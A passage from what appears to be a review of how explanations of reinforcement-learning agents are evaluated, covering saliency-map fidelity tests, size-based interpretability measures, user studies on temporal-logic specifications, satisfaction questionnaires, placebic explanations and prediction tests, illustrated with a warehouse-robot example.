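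Atrey and colleagues recommend turning each story into a hypothesis of a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They then change the game itself and check whether the saliency map changes as the hypothesis predicts. Blurring or masking pixels, by contrast, can create images that the game would never produce. They used versions of two Atari games in which they could move objects or edit the score, and repeated each test with three types of saliency map.

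In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents often cut a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball up it, and the tunnel shows up brightly on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, in which case the bright patch should follow the tunnel wherever it goes. When they moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern.

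Atrey and colleagues' other two tests used *Amidar*, a maze game with enemies to avoid. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. They froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's performance, in some cases badly, but the score's saliency stayed almost the same. The saliency map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how or how much. In the last test, enemies near the player seemed more salient than distant ones to someone watching the game. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

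Atrey and colleagues tested only three hypotheses, about two games and one type of agent, and chose behaviours that looked interesting or unusual, so their results don't show how often such interpretations are wrong. The *Breakout* result refutes only a general habit of aiming at tunnels, and the agent might still have learned to aim at tunnels on one side. But the tests do show that a convincing interpretation can fit a lot of observed behaviour and still fail the first experiment. In the warehouse, the equivalent experiment would be to charge the battery and see whether the robot still turns west.

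In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) pointed out that Atrey and colleagues had relied on manual inspection both to form and to check their hypotheses. In response, they ran a more automatic evaluation, comparing five ways of making saliency maps on four Atari games, with 1,000 states from each game.

They started with a sanity check, which replaces the learned numbers in the agent's network with random ones, a layer at a time from the output backwards. If a map reflects what the agent learned, it should change drastically. Most of the methods passed. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), responded only weakly to scrambling the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice. Huber and colleagues traced the fault to the formula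 for a pixel's importance:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

I is the original image, I′ is the blurred one, and π(I) lists the network's outputs for all actions. The formula adds up the changes for every action, including those the agent would not take. When Huber and colleagues replaced this sum with the change for the chosen action alone, the maps depended much more strongly on the output layer.

They then ran a removal test in reverse, starting with a completely covered image and uncovering 84 pixels at a time, the most salient first. If the map is faithful, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. They covered the images with either black or random noise, and measured the Q-value and the advantage, which is how much the chosen action's value exceeds the state's overall value.

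No method did well throughout. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 for advantage with black covering, compared with 0.06 for random maps. With noise it scored −0.74, worse than the random maps' −0.22. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA's maps with noise as well, its score on the noise test rose to 1.12, but its scores on the black test fell to about the level of random maps. In two games, random maps beat all the standard methods for advantage with noise, though by margins far smaller than the variation between states. The score thus depends partly on whether the maps are made and tested with the same kind of covering.

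This work made the fidelity of saliency maps easier to measure, but it did not solve the problem that Atrey and colleagues raised. Even if a map passed every test of whether the highlighted pixels matter, viewers could still invent a false explanation of why those pixels matter.

Even so, it is a good example of a computed measure detecting something people can't, since nobody could tell by looking at a saliency map that it would barely change if the network's output layer were scrambled. Huber and colleagues argue that user studies alone may measure only how convincing a map looks, and recommend computed tests as a cheap way to collect evidence before recruiting participants. Other researchers can also rerun a computed test exactly, on thousands of states. The clearer an unfaithful explanation is, the more effectively it misleads, as the false sentence about a blocked aisle shows. It therefore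 makes sense to establish fidelity first, provided that somebody then tests whether readers understand the explanation.

### Size and speed as stand-ins for understanding

Many researchers instead estimate comprehension from the size of the explanation. They count the levels or questions in a tree, the lines in a program or the terms in an equation, and treat smaller explanations as easier to understand. This is plausible within one type of explanation, since three rules are usually easier to understand than 3,000, but comparing types is harder. The evaluation of *ORCAID*, for instance, adds up the conditions in each rule and the complexity of the formula that produces the action, but for one rival method it counts rule lengths and coefficients. Any such total depends on an assumption about how hard a condition is to understand compared with a coefficient.

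Kohler and colleagues observe that counting nodes is misleading even for decision trees, because a person who wants a single action follows only one path from top to bottom. They therefore use two versions of simulatability from Lipton's analysis of interpretability. The first is how hard it is for a person to work out the action in a given state, which they estimate by the time a computer takes to do so. The second is how hard it is to read the whole policy, which they estimate by its size in bytes.

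Software details would normally distort both measurements. A neural network can call a fast library routine that hides thousands of multiplications, while a tree may run line by line. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into a plain Python program that spells out every operation, and run all the programs on the same type of processor. For example, a linear policy for driving a car up a hill becomes three lines of arithmetic, such as 0.969 times the position minus 30.830 times the speed plus 0.575, and a step that finds the largest result.

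One study trained surrogates of 15 sizes and types to imitate existing neural agents, using linear policies, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (whose tests combine several inputs), and small neural networks. This produced about 40,000 policies over 16 environments, from simple control problems to simulated robots and Atari games. A person spending one minute on each policy would need more than 660 hours, so a survey of this kind is possible only with computed measures.

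The two measures ranked trees and neural networks differently. Trees were more interpretable when measured by running time, but neural networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. Simpler policies did not always earn less reward. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a small neural network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the game *Pong*. In *Seaquest*, where each state consists of 180 numbers, no surrogate reached the target score.

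Kohler and colleagues used no participants in the first version of their paper, from March 2025. Instead, they checked whether their measures led to the same conclusions as earlier user studies, such as that people find trees easier than equations and that a tree's size affects how easy they find it. The works they cite for this include a position paper on classification models and a paper on data mining in medicine. They also found that software could verify the behaviour of neural networks faster when the networks scored as more interpretable, but verification speed doesn't measure how well people understand a network.

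The comparison with user studies supports the measures less than it seems to. Kohler and colleagues unfolded the policies partly because, without unfolding, trees of very different sizes got almost the same score, which contradicted the user studies. Agreement with those studies is therefore not independent support for the measures. When policy size favoured neural networks over trees, which also contradicted the user studies, Kohler and colleagues took this as confirming Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree, so it is hard to see what result they would have counted against the measures.

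There are also simple cases in which a computer's effort and a person's effort diverge. A processor multiplies 30.830 by a speed about as easily as it checks whether the battery is below 16, but a person does not. Descriptive names have the opposite problem. "battery_moves_left < 16" takes up more bytes than "s[1] < 16", so the version that a worker could understand scores as less interpretable. And size cannot show whether the inputs mean anything. Qian and colleagues build their trees for Atari games from 16 features that a neural network extracts from the screen. A short tree that asks whether feature 7 is above 0.3 has little to offer a reader who doesn't know what feature 7 is. (They also ran a study with participants.)

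### People reading formal specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested people on a kind of explanation that looks ideal by these standards. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a precise notation for rules about what must happen and when, such as "always between steps 0 and 20" or "at some point before step 30". Researchers often call such rules interpretable because they can be compact and each symbol has a definite meaning. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that make this kind of claim about temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

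The 62 participants saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game and a specification that limited what the blue team's robots could do. The specification appeared as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game and, if not, whether no plan could meet it or some permitted plan would lose. After practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

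Participants got 45% right on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so approving every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve too, and were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

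Such errors can arise in the warehouse example. Suppose a specification requires the robot to reach the drop-off within 30 steps and to keep its battery above zero until then. With enough battery for 12 moves, the robot can meet the specification by charging first. It can also meet it by driving straight to the drop-off, delivering with four moves left and running out of battery on the way back. Someone who thinks only of the safe plan will approve the specification. Siu and colleagues suspect that their participants similarly looked for one winning plan instead of considering all of them.

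The form of presentation did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Complexity had no significant effect either, whether measured by the number of symbols (17 to 49) or the depth of nesting (two to four levels). This is some evidence against using size as a stand-in for comprehension, but the ranges were narrow, and participants showed a slight tendency to make more errors on complex specifications. Siu and colleagues think other factors may have hidden a real effect.

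In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up with 55 participants and longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols). They asked some participants to draw example routes before answering, in the hope that working through the rules would help. If these participants thought a specification was invalid, they had to draw a route that obeyed the rules and still lost. Participants who drew routes and got feedback on them were right 67% of the time, compared with 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 62% for those who only read the specification. The differences were not significant, and guessing would have given 50%. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time the task took. The complexity of a specification again did not predict whether participants answered correctly.

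Both experiments tested something harder than simulatability, because participants had to consider every permitted plan, not just the next action. Kohler and colleagues' measures might still predict how well people can follow a policy for one step. But a worker or safety engineer who has to approve a robot's rules needs to know all the plans those rules allow, and participants did poorly on that task even when the specifications had fewer than 50 symbols.

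## Questionnaires on how people rate and rank explanations

Researchers can also ask people whether they understand an explanation, how much they like it and whether they trust the agent. The same questions work for a saliency map, a tree or a sentence, and take a few minutes to answer. The answers show what people think of an explanation, which matters if people are going to use it, but they are much weaker evidence that people understand it. One questionnaire that researchers often borrow has also had little validation.

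### Agreement scales

Most rating questions use a Likert scale, on which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement. Researchers convert the answers to numbers, usually 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and add or average them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) offers eight such statements for measuring explanation satisfaction, defined as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree that they understand how the system works and that the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough, complete and useful to their goals. They also rate whether the explanation tells them how to use the system, how accurate the system is, and when to trust it.

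Only the first statement is about comprehensibility, so the total score may not show whether people understood an explanation. Suppose one worker rates the sentence about the robot's battery 5 for understanding, 5 for satisfaction and 2 on each of the other six statements. Another rates the decision tree 2 for understanding, 2 for satisfaction and 3 on each of the other six. Both totals are 22, but only the first worker claims to understand the explanation.

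The journal version of Hoffman and colleagues' report, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), includes a separate trust scale with eight statements about, for example, whether the system is predictable and reliable and whether the user is wary of it. The 2018 report recommends such questions only for people who have used the system for some time. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should increase trust only where the trust is justified, so a higher score is not always better. For example, if the false sentence about a blocked aisle made workers trust the robot more, that would count against the sentence.

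Researchers often measure mental effort with NASA-TLX, a general workload questionnaire. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) names it as a common tool in user studies of explanations, along with the ten-item System Causability Scale and scales that researchers write themselves.

### How well Hoffman and colleagues validated their scale

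Hoffman and colleagues started with nine statements. At a DARPA meeting of explainable AI researchers, they asked 35 people whether each statement was essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. They summarised the answers with a content validity ratio, which runs from −1 to +1:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of raters and n is the number who endorse the statement. In the standard method, only "essential" counts as an endorsement. Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful", which makes a high ratio easier to reach. Even so, the average ratio among raters with doctorates was 0.43, below the threshold of 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Among computer scientists it was 0.60. A ratio of 0.43 means that raters chose "unnecessary" in more than a quarter of their judgements. Many raters found a statement about irrelevant details confusing,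 so Hoffman and colleagues dropped it, leaving eight statements.

They then checked whether the statements give consistent answers, using Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ²)

Here k is the number of statements, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to statement i, and σ² is the variance of the total. Alpha is high when the answers rise and fall together. Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, which they call excellent, but eight rewordings of "I like this robot" would also give a high alpha. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the average correlation of 0.71 they report between statements, which for eight statements would normally give an alpha of about 0.95. They don't explain whose answers they used, and the only answers they had described by that point were the 35 raters' opinions on which statements were needed.

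The last check tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. Eight students and junior researchers from Hoffman's own institute rated them. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant (p < 0.08).

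The printed F statistic of 0.455 can't be right, because it doesn't match the p-value. A value of 4.55 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. One reported score is also above 40, the maximum for eight statements worth up to 5 points each, so the volunteers must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring method.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that their scale is valid. Most of the experts they asked considered the statements relevant, and their evidence suggests that users give higher ratings to better explanations. They did not test whether people who claimed to understand an explanation could answer questions about it, and none of the three topics involved an agent trained by reinforcement learning. They warn in the journal version that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

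According to its abstract, *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) describes a questionnaire whose developers ran a pilot study, revised the questions, checked which ones grouped together, and compared the answers with quantitative metrics.

### Borrowed questions

Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers often adopt recommendations such as Hoffman and colleagues' without a grounding in survey design, which can introduce modelling errors and statistical bias. They also say that answers may depend on who the participants are and how a question is phrased. Researchers nevertheless claim success based on ratings, even when they have not tested the explanation on its intended audience or for its intended purpose.

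Gyevnar and Towers give no worked examples, but the satisfaction scale has some possible problems. Its statements leave a gap for the name of the system, so the wording varies slightly between studies. Participants rated explanations of "the trained model" in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) and of "the machine learner" in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025). Alpha in the second study was 0.746, which is adequate but lower than the original 0.86, so a scale can be less reliable in a new study than in the original one.

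Some statements also fit reinforcement learning badly. Most refer to an explanation of how the system works, but the sentence about the robot's battery explains a single turn. A worker might give that sentence a low rating because they find it unclear, or because it explains only one turn, even though they understand it. Another statement is about whether the explanation tells people how to use the system, which makes little sense for a worker who only shares an aisle with the robot.

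All eight statements are favourable, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will give any explanation a high score. Survey designers often guard against this by including some unfavourable statements. The original nine had only one, about irrelevant details, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. The risk is real, since participants in the experiments on temporal logic also tended to approve the specifications they were shown.

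People may also not separate one quality from another. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses data in which participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios for satisfaction, feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust, understandability, fairness and complexity. Scenarios with high average ratings on one quality often had high ratings on the others. Good explanations may be good in several ways, or people may form a general impression and repeat it for each question. In the second case, a rating of comprehensibility would mostly measure whether people like the explanation.

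### Choosing between explanations

To measure preferability, researchers can show people two explanations of the same behaviour and ask which they prefer. They should vary which one comes first, because position can affect the choice. They should also word the question carefully, because people may well answer "Which is clearer?" differently from "Which would you want on your screen every day?"

Suppose 100 warehouse workers compare the sentence about the robot's battery with the short decision tree, and 60 choose the sentence. Another 50 workers then see only the sentence, and 50 more see only the tree. Both groups predict the robot's move in ten new situations, given the battery reading and whether the robot is carrying a parcel. On average, the tree's readers get eight right and the sentence's readers get six. The sentence explains one puzzling turn but contains no numbers, so its readers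 have to guess when a battery is too low. The tree is duller to read, but it gives a limit of 16 moves.

Engineers would install the sentence if they looked only at which explanation people chose, but the tree if they looked only at how well people predicted the robot's moves. Both results can be correct, because choices and predictions measure different things. A worker who walks past the robot twice a day may reasonably prefer the sentence, even though a technician who has to anticipate its moves needs the tree. Siu and colleagues' participants likewise tended to prefer the English specifications but were not significantly more accurate with them.

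The 60 votes out of 100 are also fairly weak evidence of a preference. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, and if workers had no preference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. A forced choice also doesn't show whether people think either explanation is good. All 100 workers might rate both 2 out of 5 and still choose one.

With more than two explanations, researchers can ask for a full ranking or combine many pairwise choices. A common way to combine them is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each explanation a strength s:

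P(A chosen over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A 60–40 split means the sentence is 1.5 times as strong as the tree. If the tree also beat a saliency map 60–40, the model would predict that about 69% of workers prefer the sentence to the map. If the real figure were very different, a single ranking would not describe these workers well, perhaps because they judge pictures and text by different standards.

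### Ratings of reasons for moves in *Frogger*

The *Frogger* study by Ehsan and colleagues, which Wells and Bednarz also reviewed, is an example of using ratings in XRL. According to *Measures for explainable AI*, the researchers had people play the game, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and give reasons for their moves. Expert players evaluated these reasons. Another group of participants then rated how understandable and human-sounding the reasons were, among other qualities. They rated some reasons selected at random and some that a game expert had judged best.

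Participants wanted reasons that were understandable, reliable and detailed enough, and preferred those that had implications for both immediate and later moves. This preference is useful for explaining agents that act in long sequences. It suggests that people might prefer "The robot is going to charge first and will then deliver your parcel" to "The robot's battery is low".

However, the ratings can't show whether an agent acted for such reasons, so a method that produces what Milani and colleagues call rationalisations could do well in this kind of study.

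### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but tells the reader nothing new. For example, "The robot is turning west because that is its best move" is placebic because readers already assume the robot picks the best move it can find. The idea comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, who found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. If people rate placebic explanations as highly as informative ones, a high rating is poor evidence that an explanation taught them anything.

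*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with chess puzzles. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, got up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles on two tactics, forks and pins. An AI assistant recommended the right move after a wrong one in practice, but gave no help in the test. One group received only the recommendation. The second also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third read an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

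In a follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a task that was easier to explain. They asked 189 people to choose the age at which a person or couple should start claiming a US state pension. Participants had ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios, with bonus pay for accuracy in the test. After each practice scenario, everyone saw the best age. The placebic group also read that this age gave the most benefit in the long run, while the actionable group learned, for example, that someone with a long life ahead should claim late to get higher monthly payments.

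| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: participants in the test after filtering | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Chess: practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess: test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Pensions: participants | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Pensions: practice error in years (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pensions: test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

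In both tests, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group. Its advantage over the group given no explanation was not significant in chess. In the pension task, that advantage was significant for bonus pay but not for average error.

The chess scores combine accuracy with speed: each is 1 divided by the square root of the product of moves and seconds. Someone who solved a two-move puzzle without mistakes would score 0.129 after 30 seconds and 0.102 after 48, so the gap between the groups could be largely due to speed. Shymanski and colleagues also removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled attempts, 44% of all attempts at the test puzzles. The pension experiment has neither problem, so it is the better evidence.

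After each test, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7. Three were about the practice section, three about the assistant and three about the explanatory power of what it had told them. No rating differed significantly between groups in either experiment. Shymanski and colleagues also showed that, in the pension task, the placebic and actionable groups' average ratings for satisfaction with the assistant were within half a point of each other.

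This supports their warning against relying on satisfaction alone, but two of the three statements behind that result are about whether people enjoyed the assistant or working with it. Ratings of explanatory power, which are closer to comprehensibility, were about 0.3 standard deviations higher for the actionable explanations. A study would need roughly 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and this one had 63. People may therefore still notice when an explanation is empty, but only slightly.

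In the pension task, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and rated the explanations as more powerful (−0.32). But participants had seen their errors and bonus pay after every test scenario, before they filled in the questionnaire. Some may have concluded from good results that the explanations had helped.

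Shymanski and colleagues expected almost any explanation to raise satisfaction, and the abstract of the chess study presents this as a finding. But placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation in either experiment. They suspect that the explanations in the chess study annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Earlier work they cite is mixed. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations of nutrition advice raised trust as much as real ones, but Nourani and colleagues found that people's confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heat maps.

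Neither experiment studied XRL. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, do not describe the chess assistant as trained by reinforcement learning, and took the best pension ages from an online calculator. They also measured how well people learned a task rather than how well they understood an agent. Their results are relevant because XRL researchers use the same kinds of rating, and Towers has compared ratings with accuracy for agents that play Ms. Pac-Man.

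### What accuracy scores miss

Gyevnar and Towers criticise ratings but still recommend asking people about their confidence and understanding alongside behavioural tests, partly because the answers may indicate whether people would adopt an explanation. An explanation can't help people who refuse to read it, even if participants score well when an experimenter pays them to read it.

Asking for both also shows whether people know how much they understand. If the workers who predict the robot's moves badly are also the least confident, they will probably ask for help or keep their distance. If they are as confident as everyone else, the explanation may be worse for them than none, because they will act on false beliefs.

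Ratings can show how much effort an explanation takes to understand, which accuracy scores don't measure. Two explanations might each lead to eight correct predictions out of ten, but one might be much more tiring to read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues, who recorded response time, accuracy and satisfaction and found that people were less satisfied with more complex explanations. Response time is a behavioural measure of effort, but people may also answer slowly because they are interested, so it helps to ask them how much effort the explanation took.

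People can also report needs that a test's designers did not consider. A prediction test with ten questions about east and west would not reveal that workers mainly want to know when their parcel will arrive. *Measures for explainable AI* includes a checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation, which people fill in whenever they request one. The reasons include wanting to know what the system will do next, wanting to know why it did not decide differently, and being surprised by what it did.

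Shymanski and colleagues accept that ratings from experts in a task may be more informative. Their own participants knew little about pensions, so they could not easily notice what an explanation left out. A maintenance engineer who calls the robot's tree incomplete, by contrast, may have a specific missing case in mind, such as a parcel one move from its drop-off.

Researchers still need Milani and colleagues' check of whether explanations that people believe are useful really are. The check can also show that an explanation people dislike is useful. If workers give the tree low ratings but predict the robot's behavior well with it, engineers have a reason to improve its layout before they replace it with the sentence.

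## Prediction tests of whether people can foresee an agent's actions and goals

In a prediction test, participants study an explanation and then say what the agent will do or what it is trying to achieve. Researchers can mark the answers because they can run the agent and they chose its rewards. These tests measure comprehension more directly than any other common method. So far, a few explanations have improved people's predictions, but others have made little or no difference, and people are often confident in wrong answers.

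### Four things to predict

Gyevnar and Towers describe four kinds of question. In next-action prediction, participants see a state s and an explanation of the policy π, and try to name the action π(s). In goal prediction, also called goal identification, they choose the agent's overall goal from a list. In sub-goal prediction, they say what the agent is trying to do over its next few actions. In counterfactual prediction, they say what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently.

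| Kind of prediction | A question for the warehouse worker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will the robot move east or west? | Can be easy to guess, and one move says little about a long plan |
| Sub-goal | Is it heading for the charger, the drop-off or the next parcel? | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label states by hand |
| Goal | Did the engineers reward it for deliveries, or for staying charged? | Researchers must train a separate agent for every goal on the list |
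| Counterfactual | How many moves would the battery need for the robot to go east? | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |

Guessing is a problem for all four. As with fidelity scores, a high score means little if the same answer is nearly always correct. Common sense can also raise scores, since most people would expect a robot with a low battery to go and charge. Researchers can make each answer correct about equally often, but they also need a group that answers the same questions without an explanation, to show how much people can work out for themselves.

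The number of options matters too. *StarCraft II* has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions by one estimate, so researchers have to offer participants a short list. If people either know an answer or guess evenly among the options, the share of answers they know is

k = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is their accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 53% means that they know 6% of the answers if there are two options, but 37% if there are four.

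### When the explanation contains the answer

The sentence about the robot's battery begins "The robot is going to the charger", so anyone who knows where the charger is could predict the next move without understanding anything about batteries. A counterfactual explanation can likewise reveal the answer to a counterfactual question. Gyevnar and Towers think this limits which explanations researchers can test, because naming the next action or the goal is sometimes useful or even necessary. They think sub-goal questions avoid the problem, but the sentence about the battery also reveals the robot's sub-goal.

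One solution is to take the explanation away and ask about new situations. Participants then have to apply what they learned.

Decision trees have this problem in an extreme form, because people can read the next action for any state directly from the tree. Qian and colleagues gave 50 participants one tree and four states from Ms. Pac-Man, and asked them to work out the tree's action in each state. In the paper's worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, so the tree selects action 7. Anyone who can compare decimals can find this answer without knowing how the game works. The test measures whether people can follow the tree, which is simulatability in a narrow sense, but gives little evidence of whether they understand why the agent plays as it does.

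The study's results are also hard to use. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust, but they present the answers as charts, state no overall accuracy and describe no comparison group. Their four questions list values for features 2, 4 and 12, none of which appears in the worked example. Most of the values are in the thousands, far above the thresholds in that example. The questions may belong to an earlier version of the tree, but readers can't use the printed version to check which answers were correct.

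### Predicting the next action

Early studies of next-action prediction used simple games. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants had to predict and explain Pac-Man's moves. In one example, 60% of those who saw the saliency maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the pellets.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a larger and more controlled experiment. They built a strategy game in which the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. The 124 participants were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, and another saw reward bars, a chart that broke the reward down into six sources, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. A third group saw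 both, and a control group saw neither. Participants predicted each choice before they saw it and its explanation, so they had to rely on what they had learned at earlier decision points.

At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas. The group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Reward bars seemed to contribute more than saliency maps. Participants who saw the bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but the difference for the maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

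Eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent. It expected large penalties for harming friendly units, even though it never attacked them if it had another option, because it had learned its Q-values while still making some random moves, including attacks on its own side. All eight had seen the reward bars. Since about half of all participants saw the bars, this would happen by chance about once in 256 times. Anderson and colleagues also credit the saliency maps with helping people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, but only 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps, which could easily be a coincidence.

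People's predictions, however, did not improve over the 14 decision points in any group, and the effect of the explanations varied from one point to the next. At four points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could do little to improve accuracy. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three points, the control group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations the least.

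Anderson and colleagues think that participants given both explanations had too much information to process. This group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. One participant in the control group correctly predicted an attack on an enemy because it had the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen. Information overload is plausible, but the pattern in the predictions is weak evidence for it. Even if the four groups had been equally good at predicting, there would be about a one in ten chance of the control group coming first and the group with both explanations coming last at three or more of the 14 points.

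The group that was best at describing the agent was therefore no better overall at predicting it, as far as the reported results show. Anderson and colleagues argue against pooling the decision points, because opposite effects would cancel out. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) later used their data as an example in which each prediction had four possible answers. The disagreement between description and prediction is a problem for anyone who wants a single test of comprehension. A person may know that the agent weighs future penalties against points but be unable to do the weighing themselves.

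The *StarCraft II* study from the same table, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), found a clearer benefit. Its explanations come from a causal graph of how the agent's actions affect the game. For example, building supply depots leads to more military units, which destroy more enemies. The researchers draw the graph by hand, and software estimates the strength of each connection during training. If someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the software compares the effects of building barracks with those of the agent's actual choice. The resulting explanation is that supply depots were more desirable, given the aim of destroying enemy units and buildings.

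They recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them evenly among four groups. One group saw only the gameplay. Another saw a simpler explanation that named the variables an action was likely to increase. The third saw a short version of the causal explanation, and the fourth saw a detailed one. After five videos, participants watched eight new clips without explanations and predicted the agent's next action in each. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer. Four clips involved causal chains that participants had already seen, with different numbers, and the other four required them to combine chains.

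| Group | Average score out of 16 | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Short causal explanation | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The short causal explanation was significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and the list of variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. The shares in the last column are based on a second analysis, in which Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know". The averages hardly changed, which implies that people chose that option only about six times in 960 answers, even though always choosing it would have earned 8 points.

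The increase from 53% to 68%, a little over one more correct answer out of eight, is a real gain because participants had to apply the explanations to new clips. It is less clear how far the groups were from guessing, because the paper's wording leaves open whether "I don't know" was one of three options or a fourth. If it was one of three, guessing between the other two would give 50%, and people without explanations hardly did better. If it was a fourth, guessing among the other three would give 33%.

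The software behind the explanations could predict the agent's action in *StarCraft II* with 91% to 95% accuracy, depending on the type of regression. The participants answered different questions, but the gap between their accuracy and the software's suggests that readers can miss much of what an accurate explanation offers. Madumal and colleagues simplified the game to four actions and nine variables, so the benefit may not carry over to games with larger graphs.

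A comparison group can also be badly matched. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts predicted an agent's plan in another strategy game by choosing from eight options, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. Only the experimental group saw causal models, and only the control group could look back at earlier states of the game. A difference between the groups could therefore come from the models or from the history. If the experimental group did better, the models must have helped more than the history did, but if the groups did equally well, the models could still have helped.

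### Predicting whole routes a day later

Next-action tests measure what people know a few minutes after an explanation, but a warehouse worker needs to still remember the next day how the robot behaves. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested participants both minutes later and the next day, and asked them to predict whole routes instead of single moves.

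The explanations were demonstrations of two simulated robots, one that delivered packages and one that could ride a skateboard to save energy. Participants had to work out what the robots gained or lost from each feature of the map. To prevent them from relying on common sense, Narayan replaced mud with yellow squares and recharge stations with green hexagons. All 39 participants saw the same demonstrations and practised on the same maps. During practice, the control group drew the route they expected the robot to take. A second group also explained their reasoning. A third group first saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then drew and explained the correct one. The third group's task imitates a method of teaching mathematics in which pupils correct other pupils' common mistakes.

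Narayan scored each route as right or wrong, and also by its regret:

regret = reward of the best route − reward of the participant's route

Regret is lower for a near miss than for a serious error, whereas a right-or-wrong score treats both the same. In the warehouse, a worker's prediction that the robot will go one step east before turning back would have a regret of 0.34, while a prediction that it will pass the point of no return would have a regret of about 28.

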